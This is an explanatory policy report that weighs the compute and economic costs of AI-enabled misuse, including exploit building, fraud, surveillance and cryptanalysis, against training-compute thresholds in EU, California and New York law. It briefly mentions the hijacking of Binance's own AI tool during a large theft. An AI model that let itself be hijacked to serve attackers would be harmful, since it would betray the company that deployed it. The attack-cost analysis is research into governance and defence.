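The ability to build complete exploits has already gone through part of this process. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organisations given access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built the Firefox exploits, appeared less than five months later. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing it as an open model on 21 August. It is far too large to run on one gaming graphics card.

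Estimating when the same ability will fit on one card requires extrapolation, and the answer depends heavily on the method:

| Step | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model builds exploits | April 2026 | Observed |
| Open-weight model with similar ability appears | By 21 August 2026 | Observed |
| One card, if the general lag of 6 to 12 months applies | October 2026 to April 2027 | Extrapolated from 2025 benchmarks |
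| One card, if the size needed falls tenfold a year | Late 2027 to early 2028 | Extrapolated from Puri's data |
| One card, if the size needed falls threefold a year | 2029 | Assumed slower rate |

The last two estimates start from GLM-5.3. To fit on one card, the model would have to shrink from 753 billion parameters to 40 billion, or to 25 billion if it needs room for long texts. That is a reduction of 19 to 30 times:

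log 19 ÷ log 10 ≈ 1.3 years, and log 30 ÷ log 10 ≈ 1.5 years

These dates could be too late, because GLM-5.3 may be much larger than necessary, and because a developer could distil its exploit-building skill into a small model, as DeepSeek did with reasoning. The earliest estimate could be too early, because it assumes that small models catch up at long attacks as quickly as they did at science questions. Future cards with more memory would make all the dates earlier.

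Shrinking the model to fit on one card would not by itself make the attack fast. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion parameters per token, so a 40-billion-parameter model that used all of its parameters would need just as much arithmetic per token. By the previous section's estimate, a single chip as fast as a V100 would take between 24 and 140 days to do the work behind one Firefox exploit. Current gaming cards are several times faster, but a Firefox user might still receive the security update before the exploit was ready. To make the attack practical on one card, the small model would also have to use fewer tokens or less computation per token.

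## Which harms need more than cheap compute?

An attack that costs only a few dollars to run may still not be worth attempting. For somebody who wants money, it pays when:

chance of success × gain > compute cost + all other costs

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, uses a condition like this in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* to explain why many technically possible attacks make no economic sense. He was writing when about two billion people used the internet. He points out that attackers have to average their gain over every attempt, including the failures. Their costs also include finding suitable victims and turning stolen passwords or files into money, which is often harder than stealing them.

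### When does cheaper compute change the decision?

Dividing both sides by the gain gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack pays:

break-even chance = (compute cost + other costs) ÷ gain

If compute became free, the break-even chance would fall by compute's share of the total cost. The table gives two examples. Their compute costs use prices from earlier sections, 90 cents per million tokens for 10,000 fraudulent emails and $46 for a long GLM-5.2 run against a simulated network. The other figures are assumptions.

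| | Email fraud against one large company | Automated break-ins at small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Compute cost | $2.70 | $46 per company |
| Other costs | $20,000 | $10 per company |
| Compute's share of the cost | 0.01% | 82% |
| Break-even chance | 1.0001% | 1.12% |
| Break-even chance with free compute | 1% | 0.2% |

In the email fraud, the criminals spend the $20,000 on access to the company's accounts and on people to move the money. Free compute would save them less than $3. Making compute a hundred times more expensive would add only $267, so a regulator could not deter this fraud by raising the price.

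By contrast, cheaper compute alone could make the break-ins profitable. Suppose one attempt in 200 leads to a payment. The average gain is then $25 per company, and the attacker loses $31 on each attempt at today's compute price of $46 per run. With free compute, the attacker would make $15 per attempt, so the attack becomes profitable once a run costs less than $15. If the price of hacking fell as fast as the benchmark prices that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a run would cost $5 to $9 after a year.

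AI can also reduce the other costs by replacing labour. If a person paid $20 an hour spends half an hour researching a victim, the research costs $10. Having a model read 50,000 tokens about the same victim costs about 4.5 cents. Almost all of the saving comes from having a capable model, and making its compute free would save only another 4.5 cents.

### Why do most people escape attack?

Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email written for one particular person, each victim takes extra work. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that an attacker who targets victims individually must choose people with more to steal than average. The attacker can do this only if wealth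 is visible from outside and concentrated in a few people.

Choosing those people is hard because good targets are rare. Herley expresses the difficulty as a condition that the attacker's method of selection has to meet:

share of good targets selected ÷ share of other people selected ≥ success rate needed ÷ share of people who are good targets

If one person in 10,000 is a good target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.0001, or 500. The attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. For comparison, the figures Herley quotes for mammograms, which have had decades of research and millions of examples, give a ratio of about 14.5.

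When good targets are rare, attackers face the same problem with false alarms that a regulator faces when misusers are rare. In an example from Herley, if one person in 100 is a good target, someone who shows a certain set of signs has a 90% chance of being one. If only one person in 100,000 is a good target, that chance falls below 1%.

Cheap AI makes this condition easier to meet. If it cut the total cost of an attempt by 99%, the attacker would need one success in 2,000 attempts instead of one in 20, and the required ratio would fall from 500 to 5. A selection method less accurate than a mammogram would then be enough. Many people who were never worth attacking individually could become worthwhile targets if AI reduces every large cost of an attempt, not just the cost of writing to the victim.

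Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to deface a website or publish a celebrity's private files succeeds once they gain access, without having to sell anything. Someone who makes fake sexual images to humiliate a classmate doesn't need to sell anything either.

### Fraud needs accounts and a way to move money

Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easy compared with using them. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, and that this helps explain why criminals sell stolen passwords for a tiny fraction of the balances they protect.

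Other figures in the paper suggest that attacks on a huge scale can earn little. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million. Criminals who took over home computers could sell access to them for about $100 to $180 per thousand.

These figures are old, and cryptocurrency has since given criminals another way to receive payments that banks cannot reverse. This makes it easier to profit from extortion, because the victim can pay the criminal directly. A criminal who diverts an ordinary bank transfer still has to move the money before the bank reacts.

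A disinformation campaign needs accounts as well as text. Writing the 65,000 posts of the Brexit-sized botnet would cost about $4 at 90 cents per million tokens. Even at 10 cents each, its 13,000 accounts would cost $1,300, about 300 times as much as the text.

### Do more known flaws lead to more attacks?

If the difficulty of finding software flaws were what held attackers back, easier discovery should lead to many more attacks. The number of published flaws has grown. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

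VulnCheck also knew of 1,363 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2026, or about 1.4% of the total. It calls that share stable, but its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. Published flaws grew 2.1-fold, while exploited ones grew about 1.5-fold with almost seven weeks of the year left. At the same pace, the full-year count of exploited flaws would be about 1,570, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

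Other counts give different rates of growth. Garrity used VulnCheck's data to compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (Garrity, 2025) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Google keeps a separate, much smaller count, which Greig (2026) reports in The Record.

| Count of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of each year | 432 | 495 | +15% |
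| VulnCheck, all of 2025 and 2026 to 13 November | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Google, all of 2025 and January to August 2026 | 127 | 141 | +11% |

The last two rows understate the growth because they compare part of 2026 with a full year. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that exploitation, as counted by Google, rose by almost 100%. That figure probably compares the same months of each year.

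VulnCheck's two figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile. If both use the same definition, attackers began exploiting about 80 new flaws a month in the first half of the year and nearly 200 a month after that. Either exploitation rose sharply in the summer and autumn, or the November figure uses a broader definition.

The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the published total without any change in the software. Garrity also notes that attackers often begin using a flaw months or years after its publication, so many of this year's flaws may still be added to the exploited list.

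Garrity's figures for quick attacks are less affected by that delay. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though far more flaws were available. So finding flaws was probably not the main obstacle for most attackers. Many new flaws may not be worth exploiting. Cornelißen reports that over 90% of recent submissions to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fell below the two highest severity grades.

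Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. This is weak evidence about criminals' use of AI, because the people who found those flaws reported them so that developers could fix them, while a criminal would keep a flaw secret.

Some evidence suggests that AI has helped attackers exploit flaws faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. According to Greig, Google's researchers attribute the increase in exploited flaws mainly to faster attacks on known flaws and think attackers may be using AI to analyse published fixes, as Epoch AI did in its Firefox experiment.

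### Large thefts need access and patience

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

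That tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

No plausible price of compute would have deterred this theft. Suppose 20 people worked on it for six months at $10,000 a month each, and spent another $100,000 on compute. The total cost would be $1.3 million, so the attempt would pay if its chance of success were above 0.02%. Free compute would barely change that figure. Even if the thieves could turn only a tenth of the cryptocurrency into usable money, they would need only a 0.2% chance of success.

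The chance of success, not the cost, limits attacks on a target this valuable. Success depends on gaining employees' trust, learning how the company approves payments and staying unnoticed for months. AI could still make such thefts more common by helping less skilled groups with those steps.

### Biology needs laboratories, materials and skill

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic isn't looking for profit, so the comparison of gain with cost doesn't apply. The chance of success still matters, and it depends on several steps that must all work:

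chance of success = chance of a workable design × chance of obtaining materials × chance of successful laboratory work

Suppose these chances are 50%, 10% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.25%. An AI model that made the design perfect would double it to 0.5%. A model that raised the chance of successful laboratory work from 5% to 20% would quadruple it to 1%. The harm could be so great that even the smaller increase matters, but help in the laboratory would matter more in this example.

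Two kinds of model could contribute. Chatbots can explain published science and help with practical problems. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules.

Some biological models are small, so a compute threshold written for chatbots would miss them. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

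Training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens takes 10^23 floating-point operations. That much compute would cost at least $100,000 at the rental prices Sastry and colleagues estimate, so the lower threshold could apply to a university laboratory.

Assessments of biological AI models have found that they have real abilities but still depend on laboratory work. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools could help design fairly simple molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch. Later that year, King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a known virus as a template. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. These viruses do not infect people, but the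 experiment went further than the National Academies had thought possible. Specialists still had to build and test the designs.

For chatbots, the most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole series of laboratory tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

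The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a person with scientific training might gain more from them than a novice would.

### Which harms need a lot of compute?

Mass surveillance needs more compute for every person watched, and the work can't wait because new material arrives every day. Suppose a government uses a 7-billion-parameter model to read 2,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people:

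100 million × 2,000 × 2 × 7 billion = 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP per day

This is about 40,000 times as much compute as the Brexit-sized botnet needed in two weeks, and it would take 2,300 V100s running constantly at full speed. Analysing one image per second from a million cameras would take another 5,700 V100s, at the 80 billion FLOP per image that Puri used for vehicle vision. A limit on chips could restrict surveillance on this scale, though the government could partly compensate by using smaller models. But it would need only one V100 to read the messages of 10,000 chosen dissidents.

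Large groups of AI agents have similar requirements. One long hacking attempt with GLM-5.3 takes between 1.4 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^18 FLOP, by the earlier estimate. Running 10,000 attempts in one day would take roughly 12,000 to 66,000 V100s at full speed. Renting the compute would cost $460,000 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 per attempt. An attacker who spread the attempts over 100 days would need only a hundredth as many chips. A limit on hardware therefore mainly restricts how many targets an attacker can hit before defenders notice and respond.

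Cryptanalysis, the work of breaking codes, sometimes needs both a good method and a lot of computing. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on how hard it is to factor a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. From 2020, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two people broke the record in September 2026 with the help of AI coding agents. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September.

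The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and idle machines did the calculations. AI therefore replaced programming labour but not computing. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring such numbers, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Someone with a single gaming card could not do so in a useful time. A limit counted in FLOP might still miss this work, because factoring relies mostly on whole-number arithmetic rather than floating-point operations.

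AI can also find a better method of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers normally measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

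The discovery took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, roughly 100 times the price of one of Epoch AI's Firefox exploits. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, but it would also have had to get around Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview.

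## What can training-compute thresholds still do?

Training-compute thresholds can still give governments early notice of dangerous new capabilities, because these usually appear first in models trained with very large amounts of compute. They do little against email fraud or botnets, because small models can help with both. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's, and people have already downloaded many models of that size. Exploit building is a harder case, because developers keep getting more ability out of less training, and a model that can build exploits may also end up below a threshold.

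### The thresholds in December 2026

Laws in the EU, California and New York place duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. A US order, since revoked, worked similarly.

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
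| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for most models | Tell the federal government about training runs and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

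Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. But the developer can argue that its model does not belong there, under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It then considers criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

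Developers in this category must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

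*California SB 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about it on release, such as its intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

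The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same wording and the same revenue test. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened registration in November 2026, and its attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

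The laws differ in what they count as training. The EU counts all compute that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that researchers' estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training.

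Choices about which compute to count can decide whether a law applies. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on Grok 4 after pre-training, reportedly about as much as it used on pre-training. Counting only pre-training would put Grok 4 close to California's threshold, but the law also counts later training, which brings the total to about twice the threshold.

### A measure of danger or a first filter?

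The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a prominent case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), while governments were adopting them. She calls them shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also points out that no model then in use exceeded the US order's threshold, which to her showed that the order focused on speculative future risks and neglected the harms of models already in use.

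Grok 4 and other large models have since made the last point out of date, but the first two still apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Heim and others, accepts much of the criticism, including that training compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. It argues that regulators cannot examine every model closely and need an easy way to choose which ones to examine. A threshold picks out a few models for testing and reporting, and the tests then show whether those models are dangerous.

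Nobody knows in advance what the largest models will be able to do, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. Pistillo, Heim and others cite early versions of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps are partly a result of how tests are scored. Hooker thinks surprises like this undermine any fixed threshold, while Pistillo, Heim and others see them as a reason to examine the largest models most closely. Hooker is right that nobody can show why the threshold should be 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. But a threshold used as a filter does not need to be exact if wrongly including a model places little burden on its developer and regulators have another way to catch the models it misses.

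The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold. The definitions in California and New York depend on compute, so officials there who found a dangerous model below 10^26 operations would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

Any fixed number also goes out of date, and whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until May 2024, while better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Suppose both trends continue from a threshold of 10^26:

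- To keep covering only the leading developers, a regulator would multiply the threshold by four each year, reaching 1.6 × 10^27 after two years.
- To keep covering every model as capable as today's 10^26 models, a regulator would divide it by about 2.5 each year, reaching 1.6 × 10^25 after two years.

The two thresholds would be a hundredfold apart. California has chosen to follow the frontier. Each year, starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This leaves out models behind the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that those models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law.

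### Does cheap misuse refute the thresholds?

Puri's simulations concern the use of finished models, whereas the threshold laws place duties on the developers who create them. A criminal who runs a downloaded 7-billion-parameter model has no duties under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for advanced models, so the fact that the thresholds don't cover him does not show that they fail to serve their purpose.

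California's definition of catastrophic risk shows what compute thresholds are meant to address. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves a frontier model in one of a few listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The $46 million Ubiquiti fraud would be far too small to qualify. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but people planned and directed it, so it probably wouldn't either.

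A better test of the thresholds is whether dangerous capabilities appear first in models above them. If small developers regularly developed these capabilities first, the thresholds would select the wrong models for scrutiny. The ability to build complete exploits followed the expected order, appearing in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and in an open-weight model by August.

Even then, the laws may not give defenders much notice. California and New York let developers wait until the day they release a model to publish their report. The summaries of risks from internal use could reach officials sooner, but they are confidential. They also come three months apart, which is a long gap when an open-weight model can catch up in less than five months. Ord points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a developer puts its model on the EU market, so a company could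 use a more capable model internally without the public knowing.

### Can more inference make up for less training?

Reasoning models make training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In one version of this problem that Ord describes, the user supplies the extra inference compute. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like a 10^27-FLOP model by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

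In the second, the developer uses the extra inference during training, by letting a model reason at length, training a new version to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeating the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through many possible moves, then trained its network to predict the results of the search. Within 36 hours it surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without searching.

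If the method worked as well for language models, it could produce very capable models that need little compute to run. Ord cautions that nobody had shown this as of October 2025. The compute would still count towards the EU's threshold, so his main concern is that companies could make rapid progress in private.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the first argument against public benchmark results. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Even that agreement would allow the 7-billion-parameter model described at the start of this section, if regulators approved it.

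Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by their training compute and the number of tokens they used on each of four benchmarks, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude in inference. His example gives a lower figure:

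1.6 million ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude

An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be 25-fold. The appendix gives this example as the source of the 1.4, so the lower figure seems correct, which would make inference a somewhat better substitute for training than he reports.

Both figures are consistent with Ord's example, which cuts training compute by three orders of magnitude. Repeating the exchange three times to save that much would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at the lower rate and 16,000 times as many at the higher one, and Ord's figure of 10,000 falls between the two.

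The extra compute, measured in FLOP, could be even smaller. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, which he notes are an imprecise measure of compute because some models need more FLOP per token than others. If a developer divides a tenfold increase in training compute equally between parameters and data, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller model, using 14 times as many tokens, would then need only about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger one.

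The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data are stronger evidence against Ord's example. In every period he studied, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. A user therefore cannot replace training compute with inference compute indefinitely. However, his data are thin, most companies do not disclose their training compute, and he compared different groups of models instead of giving the same model more tokens. The number of tokens at which scores plateau has also generally grown.

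AISI's tests on simulated networks, by contrast, showed no plateau up to 100 million tokens. A model answering a science question already has all the information it will get, so more reasoning eventually adds little, but a hacking agent learns something from every command and can try another route when one fails. The returns still diminish, but an attacker with enough money can keep adding tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also left out the effect of repeated attempts, which help an attacker who needs only one success.

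Small models may gain less from extra tokens on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. This suggests that inference is a worse substitute for training on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla draws the opposite conclusion. If the same is true of hacking, a model well below the threshold could not catch up just by running for longer, but one pair of models is too few to settle this.

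Falling prices make the extra tokens easier to afford. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a combined index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging his data gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At 73-fold a year, a user could buy 14 times as many tokens for the same money in under eight months. At fivefold a year, the slower of the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, that would take 20 months.

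### Models built from larger models

A developer can also stay below a threshold by building on a larger model, for example through distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the EU's threshold. The company, or a competitor with access to the model, then uses it to improve a smaller one:

| Step | Compute |
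|---|---|
| Train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Have the large model write 100 billion tokens of answers | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Train the small model on those answers | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Total | About 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The total is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, even with the compute used to generate synthetic data. It would exceed the threshold only if the law also counted the large model's own training, which none of the three laws explicitly requires. But counting that training could make almost any model that learned from a chatbot's answers subject to regulation, and a developer who trained on text from the internet might not know which models had written it.

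A small company that downloads and fine-tunes another developer's frontier model seems to have no duties under SB 53, even if it removes the original safeguards, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate regulated model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Most adaptations would have fallen below that threshold, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute.

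### Do the laws cover open-weight models?

The laws apply to open-weight models that exceed the threshold. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. The EU's definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

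Some of the open-weight models that matter most for misuse may have been trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds. GLM-5.3, which built the Firefox exploits, has 40 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, its training would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens, and California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 after about 420 trillion. Developers who disclose how much data they train on usually report tens of trillions of tokens, so GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the EU's threshold but is probably below the two states', unless reinforcement learning added a great deal of compute. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below all three.

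Enforcement is another problem. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, and New York can fine a company that does business there. Neither can delete copies that people have downloaded, and a foreign developer with no office or customers in New York may have little reason to pay a fine.

### Capability tests, company rules and combined criteria

Three months before California passed SB 53, experts convened at the governor's request reviewed the alternatives to training-compute thresholds. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), divides thresholds into four types according to what regulators measure.

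| What regulators measure | Example | When they can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can make powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | It does not show how people will use the model |
| The model's abilities | Results on hacking tests | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
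| The model's impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on training compute alone, but write that if regulators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. Pistillo, Heim and others had defended it in that role, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what should come after the filter.

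Capability tests match the danger most closely. Whether a model passes a test of building an exploit doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used, so the test could also catch a distilled model. But the developer finds out only after training whether the rules apply, and testing every small model would be expensive. The result also depends on how many tokens the model may use, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. Ord therefore recommends testing with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice for advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account.

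Ord also considers a second, lower threshold, of perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. He warns that this would make the rules more complicated and blur the line between regulated and unregulated models. Since most leading models now reason at length, 10^24 would in practice become the main threshold and apply to many more developers.

Rules for companies would cover everything a developer does, including models it never releases. Ord thinks the possibility of rapid progress in private strengthens the case for such rules. But it is hard to choose which companies they should cover. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of size could miss a developer like DeepSeek while including huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California's revenue test excludes those firms because it applies only to companies that have also trained a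 frontier model. But a developer with little revenue still has only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model is.

Combining criteria can make a law narrower or broader. California's full duties apply only to companies with high compute *and* high revenue, so each condition reduces the number of companies covered. The EU's rules apply to models with high compute *or* comparable capabilities or impact, so the second condition adds models below the compute threshold. Only the EU's approach helps with a dangerous model below that threshold, and only if the Commission learns about it and acts quickly.

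### American controls on individual models

In 2026 the US government began to intervene over particular models. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

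Early access lets officials test what a model can do instead of inferring it from compute, and act before a dangerous model spreads. But while developers can plan for a published threshold before training, they may not know until shortly before release whether the government will object to a model. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how officials choose models or whether they treat companies consistently.

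The government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies would have stayed in use. For an open-weight model, the weeks before release are the last chance to prevent its spread, so early access would be especially valuable. But the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

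## Could controls on chips and cloud services reach small-scale misuse?

A company that hosts an AI model can read what its users write and close their accounts, so it can stop even a small fraud. Controls on chips are much less useful against small-scale misuse, because they apply to large numbers of advanced chips. The strictest proposal with a published figure would require registration of any group of chips faster than 16 Nvidia H100s. That threshold is about 13 times as fast as the ten old V100s that exceeded Puri's upper estimate for every simulated campaign. But the people who propose such limits mainly want to find large training runs, and the evidence is more favourable for that purpose.

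### Export controls

Officials can refuse an export licence because of the buyer or destination, but after delivery they depend on other evidence. Ansari points out that the controls alone do not let officials detect resale through a third country or stop a restricted company from renting the same chips over the internet.

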